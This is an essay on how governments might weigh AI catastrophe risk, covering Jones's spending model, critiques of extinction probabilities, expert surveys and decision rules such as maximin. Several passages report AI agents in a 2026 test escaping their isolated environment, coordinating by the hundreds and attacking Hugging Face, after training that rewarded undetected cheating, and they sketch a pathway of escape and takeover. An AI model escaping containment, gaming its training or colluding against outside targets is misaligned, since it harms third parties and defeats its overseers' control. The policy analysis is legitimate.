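Safety spending of at least 1% of GDP is justified in 65% of Jones's simulations. That share is not the probability that such spending would be worthwhile, because the simulations draw the effectiveness of spending evenly from a range he chose without evidence. Jones usually replies to doubts about effectiveness that he varies it widely and still gets large budgets in most cases, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks his baseline is somewhat optimistic.

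His curve also assumes that more spending always lowers the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post (3 OOMs is a factor of a thousand), asked how much risk reduction each dollar buys. The commenter also pointed out that people who try to reduce AI risk often accuse one another of increasing it. For example, research meant to make a model safer may also make it more useful and speed up its release. If some spending raises the risk, a government needs to know which projects to fund before it can decide how much to spend in total.

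Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions whether safety spending can be separated from AI development. During Covid-19, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were trying to prevent. But most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast companies develop AI, so part of the cost would be the technology's lost benefits. Jones takes future income as given and leaves those losses out.

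However, calibrating the curve by what spending a year's GDP would achieve may understate the effect of the first few billion dollars. In Jones's model, each dollar of the first $100 billion a year works almost as well as any other, so the lowest risk that would justify spending $100 billion is nearly the same as the lowest risk that would justify spending one dollar. If a few cheap projects could remove far more risk per dollar than later spending, a much smaller risk could justify funding them. An agency would need evidence about those particular projects, just as it would for a rule.

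Chevalier, also an economist, argues that one country's spending would benefit everyone, so other countries might contribute nothing or even take more risks with AI. She also doubts that ordinary values of life reflect what people would pay to prevent extinction. From US spending on asteroid defence, she infers a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses. At her figure, the floors calculated above would all be ten times higher. But she acknowledges that governments may spend little on asteroids because the public finds very small probabilities hard to understand, in which case the low figure would reflect a mistake rather than what people want.

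### Accepting danger for a longer life

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), seems to point the other way. Jones supposed that AI would raise growth to 10% a year but bring a one-time chance of killing everyone. In his summary of the results, people with log utility would accept a 33% chance of extinction, while more risk-averse people would accept 2% or less. But if AI also cured diseases and halved the death rate, even very risk-averse people would accept about 25%, because they care about their total risk of death, whether it comes from disease or from AI.

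This is consistent with the case for safety spending. A patient may accept an operation with a 5% chance of killing her and still pay for a better surgeon. Longer and healthier lives would even strengthen the case, because people would have more to lose.

The conflict arises when safety measures delay AI. Suppose 0.9% of people die each year and AI would halve that rate on arrival. A one-year delay would then lead to the deaths of an additional 0.45% of the population. To save enough lives among people alive today to offset those deaths, the delay would have to cut the probability of extinction by 0.45 percentage points. The comparison is rough, since many of those who died during the delay would have been old, whereas extinction would also kill the young. But it shows that a pause can have a much higher threshold than safety research that doesn't delay AI.

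### One catastrophe at a time

Martin and Pindyck's warning against judging catastrophes one at a time applies to these budgets too, because each programme leaves people poorer and makes the next one more painful to fund. If a country faced five independent dangers, each with the same risk and costs as Jones's AI baseline, solving his equations separately for each would give spending of 15.8% of GDP per danger, or 79% in total. Solving for all five together gives about 7.4% each, or 37% in total. Under the same equations, if other programmes already took 30% of income, the lowest AI risk that justified any spending would double from 0.24% to 0.48%.

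Jones mentions other existential risks and suggests including them through the discount factor, since people who may die in a nuclear war have less future to protect. He expects this to make little difference. Shulman and Thornley's probabilities for nuclear war and engineered pandemics support this, since they would reduce the value of surviving the decade by less than 1%. But the adjustment doesn't account for several programmes competing for the same income.

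The objection weakens the case for a budget of 15.8% much more than the case for one of 1%. Governments currently spend so little on preventing global catastrophes that existing programmes barely compete with AI safety for money. The finance minister can therefore assess a small programme on its own, but she shouldn't add up several such assessments to set a total budget.

### Very small probabilities

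Jones comes close to saying that any probability above zero justifies spending if the catastrophe is bad enough. He tells Gilson that "the fact that it’s there and not zero" is a reason to act, given how valuable life is. Critics can reply that nobody can prove that an imagined disaster is impossible, so this reasoning would require governments to spend without limit on remote dangers.

Jones's model does not have this consequence, because it puts a finite value on each life. By the earlier arithmetic, removing a one-in-a-million chance that everyone in the United States dies is worth a few billion dollars, and removing a one-in-a-billion chance is worth a few million. The value of removing many remote risks is also limited. A thousand separate one-in-a-million dangers add up to a risk of about 0.1%, and removing them all is worth at most $10,000 per person at $10 million a life. Where the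 available measures are expensive or ineffective, the optimal spending is zero, as in a third of Jones's simulations.

The objection is much stronger against arguments that count everyone who might ever live. Suppose ten trillion people could live in the future and each counts as much as someone alive now. Cutting the probability of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10,000 expected lives, worth $100 billion. With a larger future population, even smaller reductions would justify enormous costs. Shulman and Thornley reject this reasoning as a basis for government policy because voters would not accept the extreme sacrifices it would require. They propose that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and do more for future generations only as far as people alive today are willing to pay for it.

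## The case that AI catastrophe probabilities are too unreliable to use

Jones cites surveys of AI researchers to support his 1% benchmark, and Shulman and Thornley take most of their probabilities from one philosopher. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on such figures. They don't object to academics forecasting human extinction or to companies using the forecasts, but they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restriction to the people it affects. If it stopped developers from releasing AI models openly, it would have to give everyone who stood to benefit from those models a better reason than a forecaster's hunch.

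### How a forecaster could justify a number

A sceptic might accept a probability because it is based on past cases, because it follows from a reliable theory, or because the forecaster has often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these reasons applies to extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people at once as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI system or to lose control of it.

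A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists can estimate how often very large asteroids strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to extrapolate. An AI catastrophe would depend on technological progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a tested model of either. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* splits the catastrophe into a chain of conditional steps and estimates its probability at about 1.6%. Readers can dispute each step separately, but each step's probability still comes from someone's judgment.

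Bates warns that averages mislead when the steps in an estimate are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the risk is probably below 3%. A cost-benefit analysis still needs the average to calculate the expected loss.

Without cases or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that even a long record of earlier forecasts may not reveal whether a forecaster overestimates tiny risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. To be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster ahead,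 it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method, the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under another, the Brier score.

This result depends on mixing a few rare events with many ordinary ones. If the cautious forecaster were tested only on one-in-a-million events, about 300 would be enough to expose her, because if each independently had the 1% chance she claimed, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. A long enough record on rare events can therefore reveal a forecaster who exaggerates their risk. But a good record on rare bank failures or epidemics might not carry over to AI, so the argument about track records depends on the missing reference class.

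Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities that worry about human extinction. They acknowledge that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict AI. That principle may be reasonable for a free society, but an agency writing a regulatory impact analysis can't adopt it so easily, because it has to estimate the consequences of not regulating as carefully as those of regulating.

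### The missing pathway

*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, makes a different complaint about people who quote a "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will end in disaster. It argues that they skip the important work of examining "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes" and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures. Its two writers have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they claim no special knowledge of AI.

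One of their examples is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government. RAND concluded that a nuclear war could not cause extinction because there are too few usable warheads, but that an AI system plausibly could, by secretly producing very potent greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI system that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet couldn't also make more warheads. It's a good question, and nobody could have asked it if RAND had published a probability without its reasoning.

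They treat the Hugging Face attack in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The writers see no sign that the agents had wills of their own. They blame impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment, training that had rewarded undetected cheating, and safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately switched off. A regulator could address each of these without knowing the probability of human extinction.

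It would still have to decide how much to make companies spend on doing so, and the essay offers no method for that. The essay also relies on the fact that the alarming incidents happened during training and testing rather than with released products. This is somewhat reassuring about current products, but a rule adopted now would mostly apply to later models. An analyst could still use probabilities and answer much of the objection by estimating the chance of one specified chain of events, as underwriters would in the scenario exercise that Carpenter and colleagues propose.

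### What surveys and panels have found

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked, without specifying a date, for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The organisers assigned questions at random, so not all 2,778 people saw this one. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies to critics that almost everyone who saw the extinction questions answered them.

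AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, that about 10% responded, and that 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. On the same question, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The low response rate matters because if the people who didn't respond would have given 1% on average, the mean for everyone invited would be below 3%. Nobody knows what they would have said, and the organisers think the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

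The same survey shows how much wording can matter. The researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they answered 2098. The two questions are similar, and the organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap. They warn that even expert opinion may be inaccurate on such matters.

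The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a more demanding exercise from June to October 2022. Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes a four-stage tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants exchanged arguments and had incentives both to persuade one another and to be accurate. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

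The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026, in which the institute asked about two sizes of disaster. The smaller is an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The larger is an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Forecasters gave separate estimates of the larger one for slow AI progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

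*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Assuming governments and companies took no additional measures, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

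| Forecasters | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% (median) |
| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die | By 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid (medians) |
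| Same experts | More than 10% of people die | By 2050 | 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid (medians) |
| Same experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | By 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The Delphi figures are the easiest to misuse. Saeri and colleagues write that the figures summarise beliefs rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. If someone treated the 18 risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask for a joint probability and catastrophic outcomes are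 probably correlated. The trade publication TechTarget reported that the study "puts hard numbers" behind researchers' warnings. Saeri and colleagues themselves encourage such readings by adding that many risk-management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable.

### How much definitions explain

Much of the spread in the table comes from differences in definition. The same panel of experts, in the same weeks, gave 62% for the smaller event by 2050 and between 1% and 5% for the larger one. Saeri and colleagues say their looser definition partly explains why their results differ from those of forecasting tournaments. Their threshold was a million deaths, whereas the tournaments used about 800 million and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

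Even a probability for a well-defined event can mislead an analyst. The panel's 62% for the smaller event in its survey can't be applied directly to a rule like California's SB 53, because the survey's damage threshold is a hundred times as high, although the death thresholds are almost the same. The expected loss is $62 billion if the event causes $100 billion in damage, but about $440 million if it causes 50 deaths, valued at the Department of Transportation's figure. The survey doesn't show which kind of event the forecasters mostly had in mind. Many expected AI errors in critical infrastructure, which a rule on bioweapons wouldn't prevent.

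Personal estimates vary even more in what they refer to. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from researchers at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50% without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is higher than Hubinger's but depends on that condition, so they may disagree less than they seem to.

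However, definitions can't explain disagreement among people who answered the same question. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more. Few participants changed their minds despite months of discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor interpret its outcome as showing that many of the disagreements came from broader worldviews that had little to do with AI. Better definitions would help an analyst match each probability to the right loss, but they wouldn't make the forecasters agree.

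Published estimates may also influence later ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports putting the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and suggests that their answers probably echo published surveys. People read those surveys too, so if later estimates cluster around 10%, that may partly reflect forecasters' exposure to the earlier figure rather than new evidence.

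### Forecasts that have been settled

Some of the tournament's questions about AI progress now have answers, though nobody can yet check its forecasts of extinction by 2100. You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent* draws on a follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute carried out in September 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved, and domain experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had also put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. An AI system reached that level in July 2025.

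Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who would trust forecasting specialists over AI experts if they had to choose. Four benchmarks are a small sample, though, and one unexpected advance could have affected all of them. The benchmarks also measure what AI systems can do rather than how much harm they cause, so the results matter for catastrophe forecasts mainly because forecasters link the two. On the current panel, the median expert's probability of the larger catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Anyone who shares that view and underestimated progress therefore has a reason to raise her estimate of the risk.

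Forecasts about AI policy can also be hard to settle because an event may nearly meet their terms. The panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because the models were already out. Recording only that the forecast had not yet come true would leave out how close it had come.

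### Acting on weak evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has justified a probability of AI extinction well enough to base public policy on it. The host of the podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, but they accept that someone can have a probability for a unique event. A common reply to them is that people have to act on their best guess whether or not they can prove it. That reply works for private decisions, such as whether to take a job at an AI company, because the person deciding needs to convince only herself.

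*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities in policy. It argues that they make forecasters accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they work well alongside scenario planning. Accountability is a good reason for agencies to use forecasts that can be scored within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, but a weaker reason to use a probability of extinction, which nobody will ever score.

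The reply is stronger when it points to what governments already do. Homeland security officials and financial regulators have adopted rules without measuring their main benefits, and the courts have not required an exact probability of harm. US law therefore requires less than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but it still requires agencies to give reasons, and the median of a survey doesn't provide any. These precedents suggest that an agency may regulate AI without a well-founded probability, but they don't support putting a poorly founded one in its analysis.

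Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader who commented on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They could reply that they claim only that the risk would rise, not by how much. But that is still a prediction about the same unprecedented event, so if the lack of past cases disqualifies the argument for restrictions, it also disqualifies this argument against them.

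### Deciding from a range

An official may not need a precise probability if every plausible value leads to the same decision. A researcher quoted in Gary Marcus's newsletter proposes starting with the decision and working out which probabilities would change it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They want policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

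To break even, the earlier $10 billion rule had to cut the annual probability of everyone in the United States dying by about 3 in a million. The AI experts' median in the tournament was 3%, or about 1 in 2,600 a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100, so the rule would have to remove about 0.8% of the risk. At the superforecasters' median, it would have to remove about 6%. Someone who thought the rule could remove a tenth of the risk would support it at either median. But a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures so close to zero that even eliminating the risk might not justify the rule's cost.

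The tournament gives no reason to think those low figures are wrong, so it doesn't justify leaving them out. The true risk can also lie outside the range of forecasts if all the forecasters share a bias, so the range can't be treated as a margin of error. In regulation, the method is therefore most useful for very cheap and very expensive rules, where break-even analysis was already most useful.

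Using the forecasts this way also assumes that they describe a world without the rule. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimists surely expect governments to ban or curb dangerous AI. The panel gives a 50% chance that a government will restrict a release by 2030, which suggests that many forecasters expect some regulation. An agency that used their low estimates to argue against a rule might be rejecting the measure that made them optimistic. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor doubts that anyone could even describe AI development without safety measures, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

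Saeri and colleagues come closest to the comparison that a benefit estimate needs, because they asked experts about the next five years both with and without additional safety measures. With the measures, the average probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. But the survey deliberately described the measures only as pragmatic and cost-effective. The experts may have imagined quite different policies, so an agency couldn't attribute the reduction to any particular rule. It also couldn't use the figure to show that a rule was worth its cost, since the question already assumed that the measures were cost-effective.

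### Evidence about parts of a pathway

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024, when there were fewer incidents to study. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the Hugging Face episode and that about 700 had joined the attack. It is no longer speculation that AI agents can escape a test environment and work together against an outside target.

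One path to catastrophe might have four steps: AI agents escape, they gain control of important systems, nobody stops them in time, and the damage is catastrophic. The probability of the whole path is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Incidents and tests mostly provide evidence about the early steps. If the early steps together had a 1 in 10 chance, but estimates for the rest ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, the total could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. Better evidence about escapes would barely narrow that range.

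Measuring how often agents escape could still help an agency estimate what a rule would achieve. If tests showed that a containment standard halved the number of escapes, and the later steps stayed as likely as before, the standard would halve the risk from this pathway, however large that risk was. Jones had to assume a rule's effectiveness, which these tests could partly measure. The tests would need to resemble normal use, whereas OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards before the Hugging Face attack. The agency would also have to check whether the agents that still escaped were more dangerous than the ones the standard stopped.

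Governments already respond to this kind of evidence. A US executive order covers voluntary early government access to advanced models, and TechTarget links it to reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. Officials could act on a demonstrated capability without agreeing on the chance of extinction. Before adopting a costly regulation, however, they would still have to estimate how often such capabilities would lead to disaster, or use a decision rule that doesn't require that estimate.

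## Decision rules that do without a probability

An official who distrusts every forecast of an AI catastrophe can still list what might happen and compare how each option would turn out. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing among the options on this basis, and an invented example shows how they work.

A government is deciding whether to make developers test frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. The models bring benefits of $500 billion, testing costs $10 billion, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. The table gives the net result in billions of dollars.

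| Scenario | Require testing | Don't require it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless: no model is dangerous | 490 | 500 |
| Caught fault: a model has a dangerous fault that tests would find | 490 | −9,500 |
| Missed fault: a model has a dangerous fault that tests would not find | −9,510 | −9,500 |
| Careless rival: testing delays careful developers, and a careless one takes the lead and causes a catastrophe | −9,510 | 500 |

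If the probabilities were known, testing would have the higher expected value whenever the probability of a caught fault exceeded that of a careless rival by more than 0.1 percentage points. The probability of a missed fault would barely matter, because a missed fault leads to catastrophe with or without testing.

### Maximin

Under maximin, the official chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If she considers only the harmless and caught-fault scenarios, the worst outcome is a gain of $490 billion with testing and a loss of $9.5 trillion without it, so she requires testing. If she adds the missed-fault scenario, both options can end in catastrophe, and she rejects testing because its worst outcome also includes the cost of the tests. But the possibility that tests will miss a fault is a poor reason to forgo them when they could also catch one.

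Sunstein thinks maximin is generally a bad rule for regulators, but in *Maximin* (2020) he finds it attractive under four conditions. Two of them are that the worst outcome is fairly likely and that it is bad enough to outweigh its low probability. In either case, eliminating that outcome may pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway, and an official can't tell whether the condition holds without some idea of the probability. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and a "fat tail", meaning that very bad outcomes are more likely than usual. Even then, he hesitates if removing the danger would be very costly or would sacrifice very large gains. He returned to the subject in the book *Averting Catastrophe* (2021).

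Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, argues that the choice under such uncertainty depends largely on how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and on what officials would lose by avoiding it. He builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin made most sense for people who could not assign probabilities, cared little about gains beyond what the rule guaranteed them, and might otherwise face an outcome they could hardly accept. If missed faults and careless rivals are impossible, testing fits this description well, because it gives up $10 billion to avoid a $9.5 trillion loss.

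A ban on frontier models fits it badly. If the ban worked everywhere, the result would be zero in every scenario, so with all four scenarios included, the ban would rank above both options in the table under maximin. But if the models were harmless, the world would lose $500 billion of benefits. Sunstein raises this objection himself, warning that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

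Economists often object that only someone with an unlimited aversion to risk would follow maximin, because following it means turning down a near-certain fortune to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Sunstein answers that people under Knightian uncertainty don't know that the chance is one in a million. But he concedes that the objection can hold when officials know that the probability lies within a low range, and he thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation. An official who is confident that the chance of an AI catastrophe is very small therefore has little reason to use maximin.

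Maximin is also a poor guide to dividing a budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with lesser but still serious harms, some of which have a 90% chance of happening. A society that followed maximin might spend everything on the catastrophes and nothing on harms that will almost certainly occur. He still concludes that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability, including one from AI, are reasonable when waiting for more information would be imprudent.

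### Minimax regret and robust decision making

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each result with the best one available in the same scenario. The official's regret is the difference between the two, and she chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If we leave the careless rival aside, her largest possible regret from requiring testing is its $10 billion cost. Her largest possible regret from not requiring it is $9.99 trillion, which she would face if a model had a fault that tests would have found. She therefore requires testing, even though tests might miss a fault, a possibility that changed her decision under maximin.

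The careless rival does change the result, because if testing could cause the catastrophe, her largest regret from requiring tests rises to $10.01 trillion, slightly more than her largest regret from not requiring them. Minimax regret then rejects the requirement, however unlikely the careless rival is.

If every scenario gets the same probability, the result depends on which scenarios are included. Testing is better by about $3.3 trillion on average across the harmless, caught-fault and missed-fault scenarios, but worse by $10 billion when the fourth scenario is added. Sunstein calls equal weighting "essentially arbitrary".

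Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation helped develop, is a method for finding policies that do tolerably well across many possible futures. An analyst might model the testing requirement thousands of times, varying its cost, the share of faults that tests find, the length of the delay and the behaviour of rivals, and then look for what the bad results had in common. Suppose testing did badly mainly when reviews took more than six months and a careless rival was close behind. The analyst could add a three-month limit on reviews to the policy and run the model again. If the limit kept the rival from taking the lead, testing would yield 490 in that scenario instead of −9,510, and minimax regret would favour it again.

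This is more useful for drafting a rule than ranking two fixed options, because the analyst can improve the rule as she goes. But she still has to decide which futures to model and how many bad results to accept. The share of runs in which testing does well depends on the ranges she chose, just as the share of Jones's simulations that justified safety spending depended on his. If she reports that testing does well in 90% of runs, readers may mistake this for a 90% chance of success.

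### The value of waiting

Some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A government can repeal a testing requirement that proves pointless, after losing some money. But if it requires no tests and a developer publishes the parameters of a dangerous model, nobody can recall the copies. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. It is a reason to delay an irreversible step when people expect to learn something useful in the meantime.

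Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may cause a disaster, after which some industries can't stop using it. Society grows less worried as time passes without a disaster, so it should usually adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the potential damage rises with the technology's productivity, faster growth can justify adopting it more slowly.

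Their model, like any calculation of how long to wait, starts from a probability that the technology is dangerous. Irreversibility can also be a reason not to test, because a careless rival that takes the lead during testing may keep it.

Officials sometimes argue for delaying regulation until they know more. Delay works best if they can still correct the problem later. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) accepts "wait and see" for pollutants that clear quickly but not for carbon dioxide, because about 35% of any addition remains in the atmosphere after 100 years. Waiting to regulate AI is easier to defend when a developer can fix the fault with an update than when the model's parameters have been published.

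### Risk thresholds

Regulators can also set a tolerable level of risk in advance and restrict any system that exceeds it. They choose the limit, so it doesn't have to be a forecast, but they need a probability to know whether a system is below it. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that would monitor a deployed AI system's behaviour and restrict its data, hardware or model when the estimated risk became too high. They define risk as

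*R* = Σ *L*(*ω*) × *p*(*ω*)

where *ω* is a possible outcome, *L*(*ω*) is the harm it would do and *p*(*ω*) is its probability. This is an expected loss. Data, hardware and models each have a "risk budget", and the total risk must not exceed the sum of the three. A total budget of $1 billion a year would allow a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe, but not a 1 in 1,000 chance.

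Banerjee and Raju need a second probability because the software can't observe the risk directly. They want the system to stay within its budgets over a stated period with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. If *δ* is 5%, regulators need 95% confidence that the risk stays below the limit. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that this requires calibrated estimates, which means that when the software estimates a 5% chance of exceeding a budget, the system should exceed it about 5% of the time. Engineers might check such estimates against frequent minor failures, but they have no record of catastrophes to check them against.

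A government that applied a 1 in 10,000 limit to the testing decision would need the combined probability of a caught and a missed fault. It could instead set a limit on the computing used in training, as the California and EU laws do. But whoever chose that limit would still have to judge how likely models above it are to cause serious harm.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Even an official who is willing to use probabilities may not get a usable expected loss. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proves what he calls the "dismal theorem". The argument has four steps:

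1. An analyst doesn't know how widely outcomes can vary, and has to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
2. Her estimate may be too low, so she has to give extreme outcomes more probability than she would if she knew the true spread. A normal distribution, in which extremes are vanishingly rare, turns into a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number gets rid of it.
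3. Each further loss hurts people more as their consumption approaches zero, and Weitzman's model sets no limit on how much.
4. Far enough into the tail, the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the total keeps rising as the analyst includes worse outcomes.

Strictly, the total in the theorem is the amount of present consumption people would give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. Weitzman uses it as a measure of what future uncertainty costs people today. A simpler example with invented losses and probabilities shows the same problem.

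| Loss | Annual probability | Expected annual loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 5,000 | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 25,000 | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| $1 quadrillion | 1 in 125,000 | $8 billion | $15 billion |

Each loss is ten times as large as the one before but only a fifth as likely, so its expected cost doubles. A rule that cost $10 billion a year and removed the whole risk would fail a cost-benefit test if the analyst counted losses only up to $100 trillion, but pass if she also counted a loss of $1 quadrillion. If each loss were instead a twentieth as likely as the one before, the total expected cost would never exceed $2 billion, and the cut-off would hardly matter.

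Weitzman gets a finite answer by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum. He derives the minimum from a value for civilization as a whole, similar to the value of a statistical life. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption, and at 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. He doesn't claim to know the right value, and the cost of uncertainty rises without limit as the value increases.

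### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, argues in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and applies less widely than Weitzman suggested. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid no matter how unlikely the impact is. He thinks real societies accept such tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He also objects that scientists learn from theory as well as from samples, and that theory can sometimes rule out the most extreme values.

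Nordhaus examined falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to see how fat the tail of economic disasters is. The tail was not fat enough to produce an infinite result at the level of risk aversion Weitzman uses. This is useful evidence about wars and economic crises within countries but weak evidence about AI, because no country in the data had an AI catastrophe.

For regulation, his most important objection is that the theorem doesn't include policies. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes may not affect which policy is best, even if they make the expected loss infinite. The missed fault in the testing example is an outcome of this kind. An enormous expected loss from AI, like a high baseline probability, therefore can't justify a rule by itself.

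Weitzman had already answered the complaint about infinity in his 2009 reply. He agreed that an analyst can easily remove the infinity by limiting the possible loss, but the result then depends heavily on where she sets the limit. Weitzman (2011) repeated that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about their mathematical form.

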